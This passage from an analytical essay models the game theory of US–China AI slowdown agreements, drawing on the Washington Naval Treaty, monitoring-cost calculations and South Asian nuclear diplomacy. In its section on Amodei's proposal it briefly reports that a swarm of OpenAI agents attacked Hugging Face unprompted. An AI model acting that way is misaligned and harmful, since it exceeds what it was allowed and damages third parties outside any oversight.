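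Open models mainly help a follower reach the frontier. A country can catch up with a state that has stopped by copying, but to pass it, the country has to do its own research and train larger models, because there is nothing more advanced to copy. If the United States and China both stopped, they would also stop supplying new models that others learn from.

This makes the table's figures for outsiders too pessimistic for a short agreement. They are based on a third contender advancing as fast after the two leaders stop as before. If it made only 0.4 units of progress instead of 1 without new American and Chinese models to learn from, each leader's loss of position in the three-state example would fall from 2 to 0.8. Controls on chips and on the use of other companies' model outputs for training, which Amodei wants to tighten alongside a slowdown, could reduce the loss further.

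Still, the longer the two leaders stop, the more countries can catch up with them. A country five years behind, advancing at half the leaders' former pace, would draw level ten years after they stopped. It would not be a contender during a two-year pause, so the leaders could safely leave it out, but they would have to include it in a twenty-year agreement. A permanent renunciation would have to cover countries that are far from the frontier in 2026.

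## Agreements between a leader and a follower

Most of the calculations so far have been for two equally advanced states. When one is ahead, a rule that treats both alike can still favour one of them. If both stop where they are, the leader keeps its advantage and the follower loses its chance to catch up. If both may advance to the same limit, the follower can catch up while the leader waits.

### Four rules compared

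Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and the follower has 7. The table shows where four possible agreements would leave them.

| Agreement | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Common ceiling of 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal cuts of 20% | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Fixed ratio of 10 to 7, with growth of 20% | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 70% |

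Equal cuts would have to apply to something a state can give up, such as computing power, because nobody can make engineers forget how they trained a model.

The freeze, the cuts and the fixed ratio all leave the follower at 70% of the leader's capability. If states compare percentages, as Mosher thinks they do, the follower's position is the same under all three. If the size of the gap matters, as in the formula for V, the follower's position improves with cuts and worsens with growth.

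Whether either state should accept a rule also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the coefficients are those from the earlier example of a rival catching up (a = 2, s = 1, p = 3), and any of the four agreements also brings each state 20 in safety and saved development costs. Without an agreement, the leader will reach 15. The follower might reach 12 (keeping the gap at 3), 15 (drawing level) or only 8.

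A freeze is then worth 36 to the leader and 15 to the follower, or 56 and 35 after adding the 20. If the follower would otherwise catch up, racing is worth 45 to each, so the freeze leaves the leader 11 better off and the follower 10 worse off. The next table gives the leader's result first and the follower's second, each compared with no agreement.

| Agreement | If the gap would stay at 3 | If the follower would draw level | If the leader would pull away |
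|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | +5, +5 | +11, −10 | −3, +25 |
| Common ceiling of 11 | +2, +23 | +8, +8 | −6, +43 |
| Equal cuts of 20% | −2.2, +2 | +3.8, −13 | −10.2, +22 |
| Fixed ratio, growth of 20% | +12.2, +8 | +18.2, −7 | +4.2, +28 |

A freeze is even-handed only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. If the follower was about to catch up, both would accept only the common ceiling of the four agreements. If the leader was about to widen its lead, both would accept only the fixed ratio, because it lets the leader keep growing and stay ahead.

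The two governments may also disagree about how the race would go. Suppose the leader expects to extend its lead and the follower expects to catch up. The leader then thinks it would lose 3 from a freeze and 6 from the ceiling, while the follower thinks it would lose 10 from a freeze and 7 from the fixed ratio. Both expect to lose from the cuts. So no rule is acceptable to both, even though each values the safety and savings at 20. If each were pessimistic about its own chances, both would accept any of the four rules.

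Compensation could make the ceiling acceptable to both sides. The follower expects to gain 8 from it, so it could give the leader something worth 7, such as guaranteed supplies of minerals, and both would expect to come out 1 ahead. In the same situation, compensation could not make the fixed ratio acceptable to both, because the leader expects to gain only 4.2 from it and the follower would want at least 7.

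The leader's payoff also depends on the height of the ceiling. With these coefficients, two states with equal capability each get 3 per unit of capability, so a ceiling of 12 gives the leader as much as a freeze. With a higher ceiling, new benefits would more than make up for the leader's lost position. The danger of an accident would presumably also be greater, which the fixed figure of 20 doesn't reflect.

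### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known attempt to fix a ratio between rivals is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The limits for aircraft carriers were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers also scrapped many ships and, with some exceptions, agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

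Japan was therefore allowed 60% of the American tonnage in both classes, though its navy had wanted 70%. Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% larger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at the 70% ratio and 67% larger at 60%, so the planners thought Japan could probably defend itself at 70% but not at 60%.

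Japan accepted 60% mainly because it expected to do worse in a race. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the government's budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, thought American shipyards could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three, so a treaty that held Japan to 60% also held the United States well below what it could afford to build. In return, the United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for 60%, so the United States had little reason to offer more.

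The limits on battleships held for over a decade, though the rivalry partly moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan nearly 70% of the American tonnage across those classes but a lower share of heavy cruisers, and many Japanese officers were furious. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. At another conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for all the main navies, and its delegates walked out in January 1936 when the others refused.

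Japan was asking to replace a fixed ratio with a common ceiling. The United States and Britain objected that equal fleets would not mean equal security, since both countries had to defend more than one ocean. With equal tonnage, Japan would have dominated the western Pacific. The objection is fair, and a state with a weaker army or fewer allies could raise the same objection to equal limits on AI.

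The treaty collapsed for reasons beyond the unequal ratio. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its government, set on dominating China, wanted to keep the American navy out of the way. No ratio acceptable to Washington would have guaranteed that. The United States had also built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so for years Japan's actual naval strength was more than 60% of America's. In 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach the treaty limits.

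Katō was right about the shipyards. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to about half of American strength by 1943 and to less than a third by 1944. Japan had been better off in second place under an agreement than in the race that followed, but Katō had died in 1923 and his successors did not believe this. A fixed ratio depends on the follower fearing the race more than it resents the ratio, and a change of government can alter that even if the balance of power stays the same.

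Negotiators in 1922 could also measure fleets in tons. AI has no agreed unit of capability, so a ratio would probably have to apply to computing power. A state that learned to use its computers more efficiently could then gain on its rival without breaking the agreement.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

The present dispute began in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

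Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He does not want a halt, and he wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

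To protect that lead, he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. These measures matter more to China than the slowdown does. In the example, an American slowdown might take the leader to 12 instead of 15. If the controls also held the follower to 8.4, the two would end up at the fixed ratio of 10 to 7 without the follower having agreed to it.

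Chinese commentators objected on these grounds. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The charge of exclusion is overstated, because Amodei's third step includes coordination with authoritarian governments. But he wants the democracies to settle their standards among themselves and to keep China behind whether or not it cooperates. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return for slowing down too. The best answer is probably protection from accidents in American laboratories, but China would get some of that from an American slowdown even if it did not slow down itself.

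In the United States, critics have attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would have to be and how it would result in military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

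Bauschard's last question is the hardest one for Amodei. A lead large enough to make the democracies feel safe might also make China fear for its independence, which would give it a reason to race or resort to sabotage. Leavy's title would be fair if an American slowdown let China overtake, but ChinaTalk gives a reason to doubt that a modest slowdown would. Each further step in AI capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a laboratory that gave up a large share of its computers would fall behind by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. A permanent stop would need one, because China would eventually overtake.

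According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay, published on 30 November, and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

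### Trade pressure

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

The premise fits the example. A follower that expects to catch up loses under a freeze, equal cuts or a fixed ratio, however much it trusts the leader to comply. The premise also fits Japan's demands in the 1930s, although Japan had tolerated second place for more than a decade before making them.

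A trade threat makes refusing a deal worse but does not improve the deal. Suppose again that each side is optimistic about the race, so that the follower expects to lose 7 from the fixed ratio. If the leader can threaten trade losses worth 8, the follower should accept. If the follower believes the threat, the leader does not have to carry it out.

But the follower may also be able to make threats. In the same case, the leader expects to lose 6 from the common ceiling, so a threat to impose a loss of 7 would be enough to make it accept the ceiling instead. Trade pressure could therefore push the two states towards either rule, depending on which can hurt the other more and which gives way first.

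Recent experience suggests that China can hurt the United States a good deal. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and industry needs these metals for cars, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 China imposed sweeping controls on their export, and Trump threatened 100% tariffs on all Chinese goods in response. AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025) reported that by the end of the month China had suspended the controls for a year and the United States had suspended some of its own export restrictions. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes China's retaliation in that year's trade war as effective and says that Trump backed down.

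China Focus adds that when American tariffs raised the price of Chinese goods, supply chains shifted to avoid the tariffs. A threat that weakens as companies find new routes would be a poor way to enforce an agreement meant to last for years. It might still bring China into negotiations, and a threat tied to a limited demand, such as a two-year slowdown followed by a common ceiling, would be more credible than one meant to keep China second permanently.

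An alternative is to begin with dangers that both governments want to avoid, whoever is ahead. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) points out that an AI threat from a Chinese or American company also endangers that company's own government. It suggests that the two governments issue a short joint statement on shared risks and each designate an official. They have since done something close to that.

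### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and planned to hold the next exchange by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both points, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and said that it respected the American wording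 without adopting it. The White House did not say when the channel would open. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military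 Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these announcements limits the training of new models, either country's computing power or how fast its companies may advance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". Trump said it was leading "by a lot" and that he would accept reasonable regulations but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind in making chips. An American government that believes this expects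 its lead to grow, and in the example a leader with that expectation turns down both a freeze and a common ceiling.

China's public position is harder to interpret. According to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Xi called in Washington for competition within limits and warned against a zero-sum contest. He stressed human control at both summits but did not publicly offer to stop at China's present level. A follower like China gives up little by talking about human control, since this commits it to no particular limit and might encourage the leader to slow down.

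The measures the two governments agreed on hardly affect who is ahead, which probably made them easier to accept. A channel for reporting incidents is useful to both countries at any level of capability. The rule on military decisions could affect the balance, but only if one side's AI became so fast or accurate that waiting for a human officer meant losing a real advantage in battle. The leader would then lose more by keeping the rule than the follower would.

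## The cost of being sure that a rival has stopped

A state that joins a mutual renunciation may learn later that it stopped alone. Its rival can sign the agreement, close its best-known laboratories and continue the work in a building that nobody inspects. The first state then suffers the disadvantages of unilateral restraint while believing that its rival has stopped too. Monitoring reduces this risk but never quite removes it, so states that agree to stop together take on both the burden of monitoring and the risk that remains.

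### Two limits on monitoring

In Gan's game, each state gets 2.5 if both pause (C), 1.0 if both race (R), and 3.2 if it advances while its rival waits (T). Suppose one state secretly resumes development. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts too, and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth

1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

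The expected value of cheating falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when the chance of discovery, q, is about 32%. A chance this low is enough to cancel the advantage of cheating because a cheat that is discovered ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied, while one that succeeds ends up only 0.7 better off.

Gan assumes that evidence of a breakout turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The other state has a response window of w months in which a finding still helps it. The chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw), so monitoring deters a breakout if

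m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the response window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, so the average wait for a finding can be at most about 31 months.

The other limit is what the states will pay. If each unit of m costs a state η, the state will join only if monitoring costs no more than it gains by pausing instead of racing:

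m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, so m can be at most 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. An agreement is supportable if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both states. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 6.9 months for such a level to exist.

At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters a breakout uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each state gains from pausing together, or more than half.

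### The risk that remains

At that level of monitoring, a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success. A rival that values the outcomes as Gan assumes would not attempt one, but a government can misjudge its rival, or the rival can get a new leader who cares more about being ahead.

By Gan's formula, cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take a finding every five months on average. Monitoring at that rate would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Even if the two states spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would catch only about half of all breakouts in time.

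With the same payoffs, a state should join and keep to the pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to comply. Racing is worth 1.0 to the state. Joining is worth 1.64 after paying for monitoring if the rival complies, but about −0.14 on average if the rival cheats, because the state usually finds out too late and has paid for the monitoring anyway. If the same monitoring were free, a 15% likelihood of compliance would be enough.

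### Why the time to respond runs out

The response window depends on how quickly a state that cheats could overtake one that has stopped. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and at first advances 1 unit a month, 0.8 by learning from the leader and 0.2 by its own research. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up. By the time the gap has halved, learning adds only 0.4 units a month. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to close the gap, instead of the 6 it would take at its initial pace.

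That time shrinks during a pause if both countries keep adding computers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that breaks out later can do its own research faster. The table shows how this affects the agreement. Its monitoring costs are calculated from Gan's figures.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters (months) | Cost of that monitoring | Left of the gain of 1.5 |
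|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement can be sustained for 18.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth, even though the leader would be as far ahead as on the first day. If the leader needed two months to restart after a breakout was detected, the limit would fall to 10.9 months.

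Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

Growing computing power causes the problem, so one remedy is to stop adding computers. In Gan's equations, the follower would then need about 15 months to catch up whenever it broke out, because it could no longer add computers along the way. Another remedy is for the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors to confirm it. That makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both, and extends the limit to 25.5 months.

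Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon to support an agreement at Gan's baseline cost. If the two were also equal in capability, a cheat would be ahead at once. The agreement would then be supportable for 12.4 months if a 12-month lead were decisive, but never if a six-month lead were enough. The states that can most easily agree on equal terms therefore face the highest cost of being sure that the other has stopped.

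### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend a good deal on Gan's illustrative payoffs and cost of monitoring. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the greater temptation to cheat outweighs the greater gain from a joint pause, and by the same equations the limit falls to about 11 months.

An absolute component makes the agreement harder to sustain. With a benefit of 1, as in the earlier extension of the game, monitoring would have to catch 62.5% of breakouts in time, and the agreement could not start unless monitoring cost about 60% less than Gan assumes.

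The danger of racing also matters, and a higher risk can either help or hurt the agreement. When Gan uses the simulated 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader's threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less deadly. In that case, the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a race risk of 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

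Several simplifications probably make the dates too late. Gan assumes that findings are never false and fixes the leader's own response window at 12 months. If a leader's secret progress also sped up as computing power grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the limit would fall to 12.4 months.

Gan also makes an assumption that works in the opposite direction, treating a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the halted leader. But in the same simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to seize territory.

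Gan's game also covers a single round of decisions. A state that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating. But even with enough monitoring, the two states, like Fudenberg and Koh's companies, might race if each expected the other to.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a far longer pause in its Plan A scenario. The United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group wants the benefits of AI, but later, and its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers".

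Five years is more than three times Gan's 18.9 months. If Gan's equations are run for 60 months, the follower's catch-up time drops to little more than a month near the end, so a one-month delay in responding would use up nearly all of it. Monitoring would also have to cost about a sixth of Gan's baseline.

But Gan's cheat secretly uses its whole programme, which would be hard to do under Plan A. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system that tracks 98.5% of chips, which would leave a secret programme with at most the remaining 1.5%. The tracking technology would take one or two years to get ready.

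That changes the result. Suppose the follower can hide 1.5% of its computing power, and the hidden part grows as fast as the whole. Under Gan's equations, which assume that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, the follower would need about two years to catch up if it started when the pause began. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement would be supportable until the scheduled restart. If the follower could hide 10%, the agreement would be supportable for a little over three years. These calculations are not Gan's, and they use numbers from a pause at a lower level of AI, but they suggest that the share of chips a state can hide matters more than the length of the pause.

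Nobody knows what that share would be. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still substantially uncertain about them.

A long pause also makes it more dangerous for the deal to fail. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. This added danger matters little if an ordinary race would almost certainly end in extinction anyway, but it matters a great deal if that risk is 10%.

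Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each side keeps its newest computers where the other can destroy them. In Gan's terms, this lowers the payoff from cheating and being caught. If that payoff were 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a breakout. The arrangement would also give each government a reason to strike first if it thought the deal was about to fail.

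Verification hardware may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that it would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres each year, so if the estimate is right, money is unlikely to be what prevents an agreement.

### What inspectors see

The larger drawback of inspections may be what inspectors learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or out-arm it. No agreement is possible if even the least revealing inspection that would deter cheating reveals too much to be safe.

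In their starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The Washington treaty's limits on battleships did not require inspections because spies could count large ships under construction. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

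Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible, whereas Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the loss of security. That omission makes Gan's agreement look more stable than it is. At the start of the pause, each state has 0.64 of its gain left after paying for monitoring, so either state would refuse to join if inspections exposed secrets worth more than that to it. By month 18 only 0.04 is left, and almost any loss of security would end the agreement.

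Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one and takes place alongside other secrets. AI fits that description. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a forbidden training run inside it may look from outside like ordinary work for customers. Inspectors who checked what the computers were doing might also see military projects, or learn where to aim an attack.

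Inspectors might also pick up research methods, which would leave the leader less time to respond. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and leaks through inspectors would shorten it. Plan A would go further and make research public so that nobody could hide a breakthrough, but a secret programme could use the published methods too.

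The loss would probably differ between the two countries. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and privately owned sites, since outsiders already know much about it. That describes the United States better than China, though American companies that build models for the armed forces also have secrets to protect.

The choice of what to inspect can reduce the problem. Counting chips and measuring how much computing a site does would reveal less than reading the code it runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons, but thinks that research and changes in state policy now could lower the cost and security risk of verifying future agreements. Rivals have accepted inspectors at sensitive sites before,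 as Argentina and Brazil did at their nuclear plants.

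## Restraint that depends on a chain of other states

In chained conditional restraint, each state names the others that must restrain themselves before it will. Inspections can reassure a state about the rival it inspects, but they help much less if that rival will stop only while a third state does, and the third only while a fourth does.

### Finding who can stop

Suppose state A will stop if B stops, B if C stops, C if D stops, and D if A stops. We can find which of them can stop together by first assuming that all four do. We then remove every state whose condition fails, check the remaining states again, and repeat until no more drop out.

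If all four are willing, nobody drops out. Now suppose that D refuses to stop whatever the others do.

| Step | States still in | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D, which refuses |
| 2 | A, B, C | C, which required D |
| 3 | A, B | B, which required C |
| 4 | A | A, which required B |

One refusal has removed all four, even though A may have no quarrel with D and may never have dealt with it.

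The procedure finds the largest group of states whose conditions for stopping are all met when the whole group stops. It removes a state only if that state's condition fails even when every remaining state is assumed to stop. The condition would then also fail in any smaller group, provided that no state becomes less willing to stop as more of the others do.

Even if nobody refuses, the procedure shows only that all four states can stop, not that they will. If all four are still building AI, no state's condition is met, so each can continue without breaking its promise. The four promises are therefore consistent with both "all restrain" and "none restrains". But if D would stop unconditionally, C would follow D, B would follow C, and A would follow B, so only "all restrain" would be consistent.

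Each link also adds a risk of failure. If each of four links holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chain holds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For the chain to be 90% reliable, each link would have to be about 97% reliable. Real links are seldom independent. The chain would hold with probability 0.8 if the links could only fail all at once, for example in a war scare, but with probability only 0.2 if no two links ever failed together.

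The way the conditions are linked affects how many states still stop when one fails. In the circle above, one failure restarts every programme, so on average only 1.6 of the four states stop. If A, B and C each depended directly on D, and D's restraint were unconditional but only 80% reliable, an average of 2.7 would stop. The chance that all four stop is 0.41 in both cases.

### Pakistan, India and China

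The best-known chain of this kind concerns nuclear weapons in South Asia. India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, calling it a peaceful experiment. That autumn Pakistan asked the UN General Assembly to endorse a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region. Its foreign secretary, Agha Shahi, introduced a draft resolution on 15 November, according to Dawn's *N-free zone* (2024). Dawn had reported the ambassador's first presentation of the idea on 28 October.

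India voted against the proposal. *Brief on India's position* (22 December 1976), a secret paper by India's Ministry of External Affairs, gave three reasons. The ministry considered the proposal propaganda against India's nuclear programme, complained that Pakistan had not consulted its neighbours first, and argued that South Asia was part of a wider region, Asia and the Pacific, which already contained nuclear weapons. The brief does not name China, but China had fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

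China, in turn, told the United Nations in 1982 that it would join in disarmament once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals.

Pakistan kept making offers that depended on India. According to the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, it offered to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did too. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. On 6 June 1991 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and China meet India and Pakistan to agree on a nuclear-free South Asia. The Los Angeles Times article *Pakistan Asks Help on A-Arms Pact With India* (1991) quoted a Western diplomat on why earlier attempts had collapsed: "India first points to China, and then China points to the Soviet Union."

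Neither superpower was about to give up its nuclear weapons, so the removal procedure removes China, then India, then Pakistan. Pakistan could therefore make a generous offer while expecting never to have to honour it.

### Were the conditions sincere?

A condition is sincere if the state would restrain itself once the condition was met, and an excuse if it would not. None of the three main conditions was ever fully met, so the evidence about whether they were sincere is indirect.

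*Notes on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in South Asia*, a private 1976 brief by India's Ministry of External Affairs, suggests that India's objection about the wider region was real but not its only one. A private brief is more informative than a speech, although a ministry might also write one to supply its diplomats with arguments. According to the brief, Pakistan had argued that every country in the region, including India, already opposed acquiring nuclear weapons. If India's programme had been as peaceful as the brief claims, India would have given up little by accepting a zone.

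Later evidence makes the link to China more credible. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton that India had a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked it in 1962. But his letter also complained about Pakistan, and the Los Angeles Times reported that by 1991 India already thought it needed a deterrent against Pakistan. Chinese disarmament alone might therefore not have been enough to restrain India.

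India had also pointed to Israel and South Africa, which refused international inspections. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and accepted inspections, but India did not change its policy. This proves little, because China and Israel had not done the same, and a state that names several conditions is not obliged to act when only one is met.

In 1974 Pakistan clearly stood to gain from the nuclear-weapon-free zone it proposed. The zone would have removed India's lead, and Pakistan had no bomb to give up, although it had secretly started work on one in 1972. By 1991 it would have given up much more, since its army was smaller than India's and American officials believed it had the cores for as many as six warheads. But Washington had frozen $280 million in aid because of the programme, and Sharif admitted that he was partly trying to repair relations with the United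 States. It was unclear whether Pakistan's generals would have accepted the deal.

Pakistan's behaviour on testing fits its stated condition better. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 only after India had done so that month. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan offers India bilateral arrangement on non-testing of nuclear weapons* reports that Pakistan then offered to join a test ban if India joined at the same time, but India did not respond favourably. In August 2016 Pakistan proposed a ban between the two countries alone, which a spokesman said would be "mutually binding", the newspaper reported. Such a ban would have let Pakistan keep its weapons, so it is easier to believe Pakistan would have complied.

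The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by more than three-quarters since 1982 and stopped explosive testing in the early 1990s. Because both have continued to improve their weapons, China can say its condition for joining them was never met. But China has enlarged its own arsenal in the meantime, which makes it hard to believe it was ever close to joining.

Sharif's plan had the merit of testing all five governments' sincerity at once, by bringing them to the same meeting. A Pakistani official later told a UN committee that four of the five supported the plan, according to an undated report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted. If so, India was the only one that did not, though supporting the plan meant agreeing to attend a meeting, not to disarm.

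### Starting together

If every state is willing but each is waiting for another, a treaty can make all their obligations begin on the same day, so that none has to stop first. Lawyers call this simultaneous entry into force, and Pakistan's 1998 offer used the idea. This approach cannot help if one state refuses.

A minimum-participation clause protects a state from binding itself while too few others do, because the treaty takes effect only after a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. The danger is that the requirement is set too high.

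The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is flawed because any one of 44 named states can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it. These states all had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. India, which objected to being on the list, never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine states short.

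This result is possible even when every state on the list is fairly willing. If each of 44 states has an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them will is only about 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%.

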